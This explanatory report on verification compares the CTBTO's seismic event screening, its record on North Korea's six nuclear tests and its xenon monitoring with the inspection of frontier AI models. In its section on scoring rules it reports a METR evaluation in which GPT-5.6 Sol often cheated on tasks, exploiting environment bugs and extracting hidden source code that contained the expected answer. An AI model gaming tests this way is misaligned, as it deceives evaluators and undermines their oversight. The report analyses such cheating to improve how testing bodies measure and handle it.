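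In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in this calculation, which its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains in detail. The fitting software had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. The strongest models succeed on most of the available tasks, so there are few results to show where their success rate falls to half, and a flatter curve places that point at longer tasks. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

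METR had published something close to a parallel test about a month earlier. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved to new testing software. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks and three on the new tasks, using both the old and the new software each time. The software made only a small difference, although two models did significantly better on the old tasks in the old system. The new tasks had a larger effect. With the full update, the time horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of an early GPT-4 version fell by 57%.

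The comparison was careful, but it could not have revealed the mistake that METR corrected in March, because the old and new versions used the same faulty fit. NET-VISA and GA have a similar limitation because they share detections and travel-time tables. If a station's signal never crosses the detection threshold, neither program can use it.

Fitting the same results with a different method might have revealed the problem earlier. METR did this after the correction, comparing its curve with 11 alternatives. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, reasonable methods gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. If METR had published several of these from the start, readers would have seen the results diverge as models approached the longest tasks. They could not have identified the penalty as the cause from this alone, but they would have known where to look for it.

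Parallel running would also have taken little extra work in this case. METR needs about 1,000 runs and at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but a new fitting method can reuse the stored results, just as NET-VISA could reuse the detections from 2013. Comparing a new set of tasks with the old one is harder, because the models have to attempt the new tasks. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for the January update, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. The IDC can rerun a year of signals at any time, but a body testing AI models could rerun its tests on old models only if developers kept them available.

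The IDC's slow approach would be a poor way to handle a known mistake. METR was right to correct its published figures immediately, and its full explanation followed 17 days later. An inspecting body would have to be more careful about the consequences of a correction. If a treaty set special rules for models with a horizon above 10 hours, a 20% correction could move a model from 12 hours to 9.6 and free its developer from those rules. The body should publish the corrected figure immediately but keep calculating the old one for a while, so that states can see which results changed because of the correction and which changed because of a new model.

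### How Epoch corrected FrontierMath

Errors in the answers are harder to find this way. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems. The new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest group, Tier 4, went from 50 problems to 43.

A change like this can raise a model's score even if the model is unchanged. Suppose a model solved 24 of the original 50 problems, or 48%, and had failed all seven of the problems that were removed. Its score would rise to 24 of 43, or 56%. Scoring the same models on both versions would show how much of an apparent improvement came from the correction.

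It would not have found the errors, because two grading programs that use the same wrong answer will both mark a correct solution as wrong. The three-day trial in Vienna suggests a better method. The IDC showed analysts the events that NET-VISA had found but that were missing from the finished bulletin, and more than a third turned out to be real. A testing body could similarly ask mathematicians to review every problem on which several independently built models agree on an answer that differs from the official one. Some of these disagreements would come from mistakes the models share, but others would reveal errors in the test.

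## Screening out natural and non-nuclear events

GA, NET-VISA and the analysts establish that an event happened and where, but not what caused it. The official bulletin (REB) lists about 95 events a day, almost all of them earthquakes, which a government looking for a nuclear test would want filtered out. A program at the IDC does part of this filtering as soon as each REB comes out. It automatically calculates up to three scores for each event and sorts the events into four categories.

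### What the treaty requires

The treaty text published by the CTBTO requires the IDC to apply standard criteria to every event and mark those that appear to have natural or non-nuclear human causes (protocol, Part I, paragraph 18(b)). The IDC's bulletin must also "indicate numerically" how far each event meets the criteria. Paragraph 17 places the criteria in the IDC's operational manual, which the member states approve at their first conference. The IDC therefore can't make up a new reason to clear or suspect an event after seeing where it happened.

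That conference can't meet until the treaty is in force, so the criteria are still provisional. Experts discussed them in June 1998, at a meeting recorded in the UN's *Report of the IDC Technical Experts Meeting on Event Screening* (1998).

Annex 2 to the protocol lists measurements that the criteria may use, with eleven for seismic events, four for hydroacoustic events, and three each for infrasound and radionuclides. More can be added. Routine screening uses very few of these measurements. Its three scores cover an event's depth, the balance between two kinds of seismic wave, and the sound the event made in the ocean.

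### The three scores

Screening assumes that an event could be an explosion unless the evidence is strong enough to reject this. *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis* (Anderson and Selby, 2012) sets this out as a formal statistical test for Working Group B. A positive score means that the evidence is strong enough to reject an explosion, while a score of zero or below means only that the test can't rule one out.

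Depth is the easiest criterion to understand. The deepest hole anybody has drilled reached about 12 kilometres, while many earthquakes happen tens or hundreds of kilometres down. The prototype data centre of the 1990s used roughly this rule:

depth − 2σ > 10 km

Here σ is the uncertainty in the depth. An event at 35 kilometres with a σ of 6 passes, because 35 − (2 × 6) = 23. An event at 18 kilometres with the same σ does not pass, because 18 − (2 × 6) is only 6, even though its most likely depth is far deeper than any borehole.

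The best evidence of depth is a wave called pP, which travels up from the source, reflects off the surface and follows the first P wave to the station. For an event 30 kilometres down, pP arrives roughly nine seconds after P. Without a clear pP, depth is hard to determine from distant stations, because a deeper and slightly later event would produce nearly the same arrival times. Rozhkov, Stachnik and colleagues (2015) report that many events in the Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) have their depth fixed at the surface for lack of a good estimate. These events can't receive a positive depth score, even if they were deep.

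The second score compares the body-wave magnitude, mb, with the surface-wave magnitude, Ms. The first is measured from P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior and vibrate about once a second. The second is measured from surface waves, which take about 20 seconds per cycle. An explosion is small and over almost at once, so it produces mostly fast vibrations. An earthquake of the same mb usually breaks a longer stretch of rock over a longer time and produces stronger surface waves. Seismologists have relied on this difference for decades without fully understanding it, according to *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (2015).

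The IDC screens out an event if:

mb − Ms + 1.96σ < 0.64

Here σ is the uncertainty in the difference between the magnitudes. Adding 1.96σ means that an event with a true difference of exactly 0.64 has only a 2.5% chance of satisfying the rule by accident. The inequality can be turned into a score that is positive whenever it holds:

score = (0.64 − (mb − Ms)) / (1.96σ) − 1

The third score is for events at sea. An explosion in water creates a bubble of hot gas that expands, collapses and expands again, sending out a pulse each time. For a chemical charge of W kilograms at a depth of d metres, the delay before the first repeat is approximately:

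T = 2.1 × W^(1/3) / (d + 10)^(5/6) seconds

When a tonne of explosive goes off 100 metres underwater, the first pulse from its gas bubble follows the blast by about 0.4 seconds. The repeated pulses leave regularly spaced peaks in the sound's frequency spectrum, which an earthquake under the seabed does not produce. Annex 2 lists this bubble pulse among the permitted measurements, together with the frequency content and duration of the sound. A positive hydroacoustic score means the recordings don't look like an explosion in the water. The IDC also records whether an event's error ellipse lies entirely at sea, since an explosion on a nearby coast would produce no bubble either.

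### Sorting events into four categories

Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, a poster from September 2025, give the exact sorting rule and count the results since 2001. The program applies the rule in this order:

| Category | Rule | Long-run share of the REB |
|---|---|---|
| Not considered | mb is below 3.5 | 35% |
| Insufficient data | The program could not calculate any score | 19% |
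| Screened out | At least one score is positive | 32% |
| Not screened out | At least one score exists, and none is positive | 14% |

In the first of two invented examples, an earthquake under an ocean trench has an mb of 4.6, an Ms of 4.3, a σ of 0.12 and a depth of 35 ± 6 kilometres. Its depth score is positive. The magnitudes give 0.3 + 0.24 = 0.54, which is below 0.64, so the magnitude score is also positive, at about 0.45. Either score is enough to screen the event out.

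The other event is a collapse in an inland mine, with an mb of 4.2, an Ms of 3.3 and a σ of 0.15. The analyst has fixed its depth at the surface and no hydroacoustic station recorded it, so the screening depends only on its magnitudes. They give 0.9 + 0.29 = 1.19, well above the limit, and a score of about −1.9. The collapse is therefore "not screened out". If no station had measured its surface waves, it would have been "insufficient data". If its mb had been 3.4, the program would have classed it as "not considered" without using the scores.

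Real mines produce the same variety. Alvizuri, Kvaerna and Dando (2023), in *Seismic source characterization and screening for three mining events*, looked up how the IDC had classified three of them:

- **Kiruna, Sweden, 2020.** An event in an underground iron mine, with an mb of 4.7, was not screened out. Its score was −2.03.
- **Tennessee, 2021.** An event in a limestone mine, with an mb of 4.0, had no Ms and therefore insufficient data.
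- **Kola Peninsula, Russia, 2022.** An event at an apatite mine, with an mb of 4.0 and an Ms of 3.6, was screened out with a score of 0.23.

The Russian mine is close to where the Soviet Union set off nuclear explosions in 1972 and 1984, yet the event there was the only one of the three that the IDC screened out. The slides give Kiruna's Ms as 3.9 in one place and 3.0 in another, but both are too low to screen the event out. The score formula above reproduces both published scores if σ was about 0.10 for the Russian event and 0.08 for Kiruna, using the Ms of 3.9. Both values of σ are plausible for magnitudes averaged over many stations, so the IDC's formula is probably the same or very similar.

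### What the shares mean

The IDC removes the screened-out events from the REB and issues the rest as the Standard Screened Event Bulletin (SSEB). The SSEB contains about 68% of the events in the REB, or between 60 and 65% in years with an exceptionally large earthquake.

At 95 events a day, about 13 are "not screened out", meaning that the program had some evidence but none strong enough to exclude an explosion. That is almost 5,000 events a year, while the world has had six known nuclear explosions this century, so the category can't be an accusation. The protocol also rules out treating it as one, because it leaves the final judgement on every event to states.

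Events in the other two categories, "not considered" and "insufficient data", are not cleared. Together these categories cover more than half of the REB, and a small or muffled nuclear test would most likely fall into one of them. Villagrán and colleagues found that screening works much better for larger events. Between mb 3.5 and 4, the program screens out about 45% of events and has insufficient data for 38%. For the largest events, it screens out about 95% and has insufficient data for only 2%. Screening is therefore weakest at the magnitudes a state trying to hide a test would aim for.

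The database stores an uncalculated score as −999, but the IDC's secure website displays it as 0, which is also the highest score that does not screen an event out. A user who looked only at the scores could mistake an event with no screening evidence for a borderline case, though the category shown next to the score distinguishes the two.

### How a North Korean test nearly disappeared

The rule comparing mb and Ms used to be more generous. Until about 2010, the IDC screened out events that lay above this line by more than the measurement error:

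Ms = 1.25 × mb − 2.2

North Korea's second nuclear test, in May 2009, had an mb of 4.5 (averaged over 45 stations) and an Ms of 3.6 (averaged over 15). At that mb, the line is at an Ms of 3.43, so the test was on the earthquake side. It stayed in the SSEB only because the margin, less than 0.2, was within the measurement error.

Koch then checked the surface waves himself in *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event*. One of the 15 stations had no usable signal. The stations with high readings were nearly all to the west and northwest of the test site, and he found seven more stations in that direction whose signals the IDC had not used. Six of the seven gave an Ms above 3.6. Including them raised the average to 3.74, further onto the earthquake side. He concludes that the test "may have been likely" to be screened out with the extra data. In a short 2010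 abstract, *Analysis of Reviewed Event Bulletin reported surface wave magnitudes*, he uses the firmer wording "most likely".

More stations normally improve a monitoring system, but in this case they would have helped to screen out a nuclear explosion that North Korea had announced. The country's first test, in 2006, had also come close to the screening line.

The current rule replaced the slope of 1.25 with a slope of 1. Selby, Marshall and Bowers made the scientific case for this slope in a 2012 paper, *mb : Ms event screening revisited*. The change matters most for small events, as the lines show when the error margin is left out:

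| mb | Ms needed under the old line | Ms needed under the new line |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.80 | 3.36 |
| 4.5 | 3.43 | 3.86 |
| 5.0 | 4.05 | 4.36 |
| 6.0 | 5.30 | 5.36 |

An event with an mb of 4.5 now needs an Ms above 3.86 to count as an earthquake. Both Ms values for the 2009 test, the original 3.6 and Koch's 3.74, are below that, so the test would stay in the SSEB however small the measurement error.

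The size of the error matters almost as much as the slope. Anderson and Selby showed this with the same test, using slightly different magnitudes. Their statistic is:

Z = ((Ms − mb) + 1.4) / √(0.15 + 0.1/n)

A typical explosion has an Ms about 1.4 below its mb. The 0.1 represents noise at individual stations, which averages out as the number of stations, n, increases. The 0.15 represents differences between explosions, which affect every station alike. For the 2009 test, with an Ms of 3.687, an mb of 4.62 and 27 stations, Z is about 1.2. An explosion would give a value at least that high about 12% of the time, so this result doesn't rule out an explosion.

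If adding stations reduced all the error, 27 stations would lower the denominator from 0.39 to about 0.10. Z would then be almost 5, and the calculation would reject an explosion with near certainty. Anderson and Selby found that the standard error in common use had this effect even with the better slope. The IDC's limit of 0.64 seems to allow for the shared error already, since 1.4 − 1.96 × √0.15 is 0.64.

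The drawback of the new rule is that it screens out fewer small earthquakes. The share of REB events in the "not screened out" category rose from 3.9% in 2009 to 10.0% in 2010 and later settled at around 14%. The timing fits the rule change, though the growing network probably contributed by supplying data on events that previously had none.

### Why states turned down another criterion

A fourth score compares P and S waves at stations within about 2,000 kilometres of the event. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces strong P waves, while an earthquake slides one block of rock past another and produces strong S waves. The method can work for small events whose surface waves are too weak to measure. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* describes how the prototype data centre had tried it, along with depth, magnitudes and offshore location,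 on events from 1996 and 1997.

Working Group B decided at its 49th session not to use the P/S ratio score for screening. The reason given is that it would increase the risk of screening out an explosion. Rock along the waves' path weakens P and S waves by different amounts, and the difference varies by region, so a ratio typical of an earthquake in one place may be typical of an explosion in another. The IDC still calculates the score and stores it in the database.

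The sorting rule makes any extra criterion risky, because a single positive score removes an event. Suppose each criterion has a 2.5% chance of wrongly excluding a particular explosion, and the errors are independent. With three criteria, the chance that at least one wrongly excludes it is 1 − 0.975³, or 7.3%. With four it is 9.6%. Anderson and Selby describe a standard remedy of making each test stricter as the number of tests grows. To keep the total at 2.5% with three criteria, each would need a limit of about 0.84%. The IDC would then screen out fewer earthquakes with its existing criteria, and adding a criterion that works well only in some regions may not make up for that loss.

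States that disagree can have the IDC apply their own criteria, and a state that trusts the P and S comparison in its own region could presumably include it among them.

### Few users want the screened bulletin

The IDC emails its bulletins to subscribers. The REB has 117 subscriptions, but the version with scores and categories has only 31 and the SSEB has 15. Villagrán and colleagues suggest that this may reflect less interest in the screened products. They consider screening very important for the treaty, and point out that the IDC's training courses for national data centres include no lectures or exercises on it.

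Lack of training can't be the whole explanation, because the SSEB isn't very useful on its own. It removes only a third of the events, and the version with categories includes those as well as everything in the SSEB. A national centre with good analysts will want to see the whole REB and apply its own judgement, particularly in its own region. Centres with few analysts need a shorter list most, but the SSEB's 65 or so events a day are still too many to study by hand. Users can also look at categories on the secure website without subscribing, so the numbers probably understate how many people use them.

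### Scoring rules for AI tests

Rules fixed in advance matter at least as much in AI testing, where the choice of rule can affect the result more than the model's performance does. In a June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (the length of task at which it succeeds half the time). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same testing software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

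The estimate depends on how METR counts these attempts:

| Attempts with cheating count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

An invented example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester leaves out the cheating attempts and 80% if they count as successes. The 40% figure is too low if the model could have solved some of those four tasks honestly, and the 80% figure is too high if it couldn't. When METR left out GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

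METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this rule put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR could have published only the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours, but it gave all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

An inspecting body would need a rule that allows it to do the same. Suppose a treaty set special requirements for models with a time horizon above 50 hours. If cheating counts as failure, even the top of GPT-5.6 Sol's interval is below the limit, so the model is exempt. If cheating counts as success, the model is far above the limit. Following the IDC's approach, the body would assume that the model might exceed the limit and exempt it only if the evidence rejected this. It could therefore calculate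 the result under each counting rule that states had agreed beforehand, and report "insufficient data" when the results fall on different sides of the limit.

This result would have to be clearly different from a pass. In Vienna, events with insufficient data stay in the screened bulletin, and a model with insufficient data should likewise stay subject to the special requirements until a better test gives a conclusive result. The body should also say why the data were insufficient, because a broken test and a model that keeps cheating call for different responses. If the tasks had bugs, the body should fix them and retest at its own expense.

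A state can't easily prevent distant stations from measuring a large explosion, but a developer can strongly influence whether its model cheats, refuses tasks or underperforms, and so whether a test produces enough evidence. A developer who expected a bad result might prefer a finding of "insufficient data" if it had no consequences, but counting that finding as a violation would penalise honest developers for the inspectors' poor tests. Keeping the requirements in place while testing continues seems a reasonable compromise, provided the body has a deadline for the next test and can't leave the model's status unresolved indefinitely.

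The agreed rules would have to cover the instructions as well as the scoring. METR believes the prompts in its testing software and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A body that chose the wording separately for each model could therefore alter the result without changing the scoring rule.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the post before publication, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. Such expert judgement is useful when a test fails, but an inspecting body should publish it separately from the test result and should not need the developer's approval to publish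 either.

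## The six North Korean tests, 2006 to 2017

North Korea's six underground tests are the only known nuclear explosions since the monitoring system began provisional operation, so they are the only real cases by which to judge it. The IDC's software detected all six quickly, but identifying them took longer. The old screening rule nearly removed the 2009 test from the bulletin, and at least one other test was also difficult to identify.

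### Three separate tasks

The CTBTO's *2009 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2009) separates three tasks. *Detection* means finding signals from a single source and estimating its time and location. *Recognition* means establishing that the source was an explosion rather than an earthquake. *Nuclear proof* requires finding radioactive particles or gases, because chemical explosions produce similar seismic waves.

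The network detected all six tests, but the CTBTO attributed xenon detections to only two of them, those in 2006 and 2013. The table's magnitudes and most of its final ellipse areas come from Kitov and colleagues, and the rest comes mainly from the CTBTO's announcements.

| Test | mb | Stations in first automatic list | Stations in REB | First list issued | REB issued | Error ellipse in first list, then REB | Radionuclides |
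|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 13 | 22 | Within 2 hours | Late on 11 October | 2,500, then 880 km² | Xenon-133 in Canada after 12 days |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 23 | 61 | After 1.5 hours | Within 48 hours | 860, then 265 km² | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | Up to 25 | 96 | After just over 1 hour | After about 38 hours | At most 820, then 181 km² | Two xenon isotopes in Japan after 55 days, less in Russia |
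| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 27 | 77 | After about 1 hour | Next day | Not given, then 193 km² | Inconclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 25 | Over 100 | Shortly afterwards | Not given | Not given, then 153 km² | None reported |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 36 | 134 | After about 1 hour | 5 September | Not given, then 109 km² | None |

Some of these figures need qualifying. For the 2013 test, the CTBTO (2013) gave the first location as accurate to 16.2 kilometres, which implies an ellipse of at most about 820 square kilometres. For the January 2016 test, the CTBTO's *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016) gives the final ellipse as 214 square kilometres instead of 193. The CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016) gives neither a date for the REB nor a radionuclide result.

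Once the treaty is in force, the REB will be due 48 hours after the end of the day of an event. All five bulletins with a known date met this deadline, but only with special effort. The secretariat hurried the 2006 bulletin because governments were so interested in the test, and in 2013 analysts worked around the clock, according to the CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013). The IDC can evidently meet the deadline for a single urgent day, but perhaps cannot yet do so every day.

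### The first test, in 2006

The 2006 test was the hardest to detect. Yao and colleagues estimated its yield at about 480 tonnes of TNT (listed in core-man's *North Korea Nuclear Tests*), slightly below the 500 tonnes that Floyd gives as the network's present threshold. Fewer than 60% of the stations were contributing data at the time. An array in South Korea, about 440 kilometres from the test site, recorded the explosion, but the IDC was not yet using its data. A closer array, at Ussuriysk in Russia, did not start operating until 2008.

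GA still found the explosion easily. SEL3 listed it with 13 defining phases, the wave arrivals that the software uses to calculate a location. If all 13 were first P waves at primary stations, with usable directions and slownesses, their total score would be between 18.2 and 23.4, depending on how many of the stations were arrays. The minimum score for an automatic list is 3.55, so three of those arrivals would have been enough on score alone.

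The automatic location was less satisfactory. Pearce reports in *North Korea* that the error ellipse on SEL1 covered almost 2,500 square kilometres, while the treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000. Analysts reduced the ellipse to 880 by adding data from another primary station and several auxiliary ones, so human review made the area small enough to inspect. By 2009 the network had more stations, and the first automatic ellipse was already within the limit.

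Analysts could also use recordings that the software had processed incorrectly. Matsushiro, in Japan, was the only primary array within 1,000 kilometres of the test site that was in IDC operations for both of the first two tests, and it recorded both clearly. However, NORSAR's *Seismic Monitoring of the North Korea Nuclear Test Site* (2010) explains that signals there differ so much from one seismometer to the next that the software got the wave type or direction wrong. The array therefore contributed nothing to the automatic locations, although analysts could use its arrival times in the reviewed ones.

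The reviewed locations the IDC published were fairly accurate. They differ from Yao and colleagues' later estimates by about 8 kilometres for the 2006 test and 1 to 3 kilometres for the next three.

Screening was less conclusive. The Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) for 9 October 2006 contained more than 100 events, and screening left ten as possible explosions. North Korea had announced six days earlier that it would carry out a test, so governments hardly needed the screening to pick out the right event. Without the announcement, they would have had ten candidates.

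### Tracing the xenon to North Korea

Proof that the explosion was nuclear took 12 days and depended on one station. Only ten of the planned 40 noble gas systems were in place, none of them near North Korea. As expected after a well-contained explosion, the nearest particle stations, in Japan and Alaska, found nothing relevant, and neither did laboratories that remeasured their filters.

Saey, Becker and Wotawa of the CTBTO used weather data to model where xenon from the test site would travel. They predicted it would reach Yellowknife in northern Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, on 22 October and peak there on 23 and 27 October. The Yellowknife station recorded xenon-133 peaks on 21 and 25 October, two days earlier than predicted but the same four days apart.

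The double peak is weak evidence of when the gas escaped, because the model predicted the same pattern for releases that began up to two days later. The mountains of Alaska and northern Canada apparently shaped the pattern. The team made a better argument by tracing the air backwards from Yellowknife and excluding other known sources closer to the station. They concluded that the most realistic source was a release typical of a one-kiloton nuclear explosion, at the time of the seismic event.

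The CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* calls the xenon reading consistent with a release from North Korea, while its later overview, *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, treats it as confirmation. The cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the time and place in the model came from the seismic stations, and the xenon alone would not have pointed to North Korea. Even so, the xenon was more valuable in 2006 than it would have been after a larger test, because a government could conceivably fake a test as small as that one by packing 480 tonnes of ordinary explosive into a tunnel.

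### No xenon in 2009

The second test was larger, and the network by then had 22 noble gas systems, including new ones in China, Japan and Russia. The CTBTO's *Homing in on the event* (2009) predicted that radioactive xenon could reach stations in Japan, Russia and the Philippines between 1 and 3 June. No station found any. Discover's *The Mystery of the Missing Xenon* reported that it might already be too late to detect it, since the gas decays.

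The most likely explanation is that the rock held the gas in. Kitov and colleagues use a rule for how deep an explosion of W kilotons in hard rock should be:

depth = 100 × W^(1/3) metres

Yao and colleagues put the 2009 test at 7.7 kilotons and a depth of 690 metres, about three and a half times the 200 metres that the rule requires. Kitov and colleagues think the North Korean tests were generally deeper than necessary, which would explain why so little radioactivity escaped. But depth estimates vary widely. For the 2013 test, Kitov and colleagues estimate 1,600 metres, while Yao and colleagues estimate 490.

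The test was also harder than usual to recognise. The next day, the CTBTO told its member states that the signals had distinct characteristics of an explosion but also some earthquake-like ones, according to the statement in Scoop's *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test* (2009). The main evidence that the explosion was nuclear is North Korea's announcement and the size of the blast, which would have taken thousands of tonnes of ordinary explosive to match. That evidence is strong, but it would be much weaker for a small, unannounced test. A missing xenon signal wouldn't prove that an event wasn't nuclear either, because a well-buried device may leave none.

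### Late xenon in 2013, and none in 2017

A month after the 2013 test, the CTBTO had still found no xenon from it. The station at Takasaki in Japan detected xenon-133 and xenon-131m 55 days after the explosion. The station at Ussuriysk in Russia detected lower levels.

The ratio of the two isotopes gave an approximate age for the gas. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days, and xenon-131m has one of about twelve. Over 55 days, decay alone reduces the amount of xenon-133 by a factor of roughly 1,400, but the amount of xenon-131m by a factor of only about 25. The measured ratio was consistent with fission more than 50 days earlier, and the atmospheric model showed that the test site was a possible source.

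These two results agree well with the date and place of the test, but a reactor also produces xenon by fission. In a statement published in Scoop's *CTBTO Detects Radioactivity Consistent with Nuclear Test* (2013), the CTBTO's Mika Nikkinen said his team was still ruling out other possible sources. The CTBTO suggested that the gas might have seeped through the rock or escaped because of activity at the site. If North Korea released it by opening a tunnel in April, for example, the detection depended as much on North Korea's carelessness as on the monitoring network.

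Evidence from the January 2016 test was more ambiguous. *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* reports that an IMS station in Japan detected radioactive xenon seven weeks later. The CTBTO said that several of its measurements could have come from the test or from other sources.

The 2017 test was by far the largest, yet the network found no radioactivity from it. The CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) states that the explosion could be classified as nuclear only after somebody detected matching radioactivity in the air. By that standard, the network never confirmed that the best-recorded of the six tests was nuclear. A larger explosion is easier to detect and locate, but it does not necessarily leak more radioactive gas.

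### Collapses, aftershocks or hidden tests

An underground nuclear explosion leaves a cavity in the rock, and its roof may collapse minutes or months later. The collapse and aftershocks in the damaged rock also produce seismic waves, so analysts have to consider whether a small event at the site is another test.

The IDC's software detected a second event eight and a half minutes after the 2017 explosion. According to 38 North's *Sixth Nuclear Test Detected at Punggye-ri, Declared to be a Hydrogen Bomb* (2017), it was possibly a landslide or other earth movement, and less likely a small explosion. Four days after the test, the CTBTO said the event was not an explosion, and by April 2018 it had mounting evidence of a cavity collapse.

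Two more events followed on 23 September. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said they were unlikely to be man-made, but the US Geological Survey could not say whether the larger one was natural, Fortune (2017) reported. The survey's seismologist had assigned a depth of 5 kilometres because the data did not determine it well. The IDC had located one event with only three stations and the other with only four. Zhao and colleagues later used 255 stations, many much closer, to study the explosion and three of the events that followed, as the Seismological Society of America describes. They concluded that none of those three events was a nuclear explosion.

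Before September 2016, the IDC had listed nothing near the site except the explosions themselves, so the earlier tests seemed to have had no aftershocks. Cross-correlation found the first known aftershock, which came two days after the fifth test. Kitov and colleagues later used 23 of the dozens of aftershocks from the fifth and sixth tests, together with the explosions, as templates to search recordings back to January 2009. They required at least 20 matches between templates and the recordings at two arrays, with consistent times and sizes.

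The search found nine small events, seven after the 2013 test and two after the January 2016 test. The largest happened on 25 May 2014, 467 days after the 2013 explosion, and its signals were about a tenth as strong as those of the 2006 test.

Kitov and colleagues conclude that these events were aftershocks, not hidden nuclear tests. The largest event scored 26.9 against one aftershock template at the South Korean array, while the best explosion template reached only 7.5. The search found no similar events between January 2009 and the 2013 test, which counts against ordinary earthquakes as the cause. The researchers interpret the largest events as cavity collapses in which the broken rock did not reach the surface.

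The shape of the signals is good evidence against hidden explosions, but the events are less certain than those in the REB. Most of the signals are too weak for an analyst to confirm by eye, and detection at two arrays is not enough for an event to be included in the REB. The arrays also lie in nearly opposite directions from the test site, so the difference in arrival times would be almost the same for an event further east or west. No independent group appears to have checked the nine events.

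Researchers are also unsure which cavity collapsed when. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021) reports a collapse almost immediately after the sixth test, but none within several months of the third, fourth or fifth. Kitov and colleagues can't rule out that one of the sixth test's supposed aftershocks was the collapse of the fourth test's cavity.

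The long delay in noticing these events is more worrying for the treaty. If the one in May 2014 had been a very small test, states would have had no bulletin entry to examine, and only somebody who already had suitable templates would have found it in the recordings, years later.

### Why these were easy cases

North Korea announced all six tests, the first in advance and the others on the same day, so governments never had to decide whether an unexplained event in the bulletin was a secret test. All six took place within a few kilometres of one another, in a region with few natural earthquakes. The hard rock transmitted seismic waves well, and there is no sign that North Korea tried to muffle the explosions by setting them off in a large chamber.

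The first test made later ones at the same site easier to recognise. To measure this advantage, NORSAR added weakened copies of the first two tests' signals to more than three years of recordings from the Matsushiro array, one every 20 minutes. Using the 2006 test as a template, its program found 95% of the copies of the 2009 test at a magnitude of about 3.0, and half at about 2.6. At the threshold NORSAR chose, the real recordings produced only seven detections, including the two tests themselves. These results are impressive for a single awkward array, but they apply only to explosions near a previously recorded one.

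Six successes would be a small sample even if the tests had varied more. A system that detected only 61% of tests would still have a 5% chance of detecting all six, since 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. North Korea's announcements provide an independent check, because everyone would have noticed if the IDC had missed a declared test. Secret tests have no such check, so if the network and everyone else had missed one, the record would not show the failure.

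The 2006 result remains the best evidence in the system's favour, because that explosion was small and much of the network was missing.

### Separate results for AI tests

The same three tasks arise when a grader reports that a declared model has broken into a simulated company network. Detection is finding the command that copied the file. Recognition is checking that the model really got past the defences. The third task is judging whether the model could also break into a real network, which a treaty would presumably be meant to prevent.

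If an inspecting body published only one overall success rate, a weak answer to that last question could look better than it was. The body should report a separate rate for each task and state in how many cases the developer had told inspectors what to look for.

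## Radioactive xenon and the background from medical isotope production

Radioactive xenon that leaks from an underground explosion can prove that the explosion was nuclear. The gas doesn't settle on the ground, which makes its spread easier to model, as *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test using long-range atmospheric transport* explains. But plants that make medical isotopes release the same gas, so some stations routinely detect it when nobody has tested a weapon.

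### Four isotopes that decay at different speeds

The IDC looks for four xenon isotopes. *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution* (Hoffman and Berg, 2018) gives their half-lives, and the last column is calculated from these. An "m" marks an excited form of the nucleus.

| Isotope | Half-life | Share left after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.1 hours | About one part in 90 million |
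| Xenon-133m | 2.19 days | 4% |
| Xenon-133 | 5.24 days | 27% |
| Xenon-131m | 11.9 days | 56% |

Xenon-133 is usually by far the most abundant of the four. Xenon-135 decays so quickly that detecting it points to very recent fission. Xenon-131m lasts longest but is hard to identify, because only about 2% of its decays produce its characteristic gamma ray.

### From air sample to screened bulletin

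A particle station draws air through a filter for a day, leaves the filter for another day while short-lived natural radioactivity decays, and measures the filter on the third day. A noble gas system typically collects a sample for one day and measures it for another, though some collect for only 12 hours. Tchekounang Njila and Ekimov's *Air Quality Impact on the Sampling Possibilities of the International Monitoring System* gives the network's design goal as a 90% chance of detecting, within 14 days, a one-kiloton explosion that happens in the atmosphere or vents into it.

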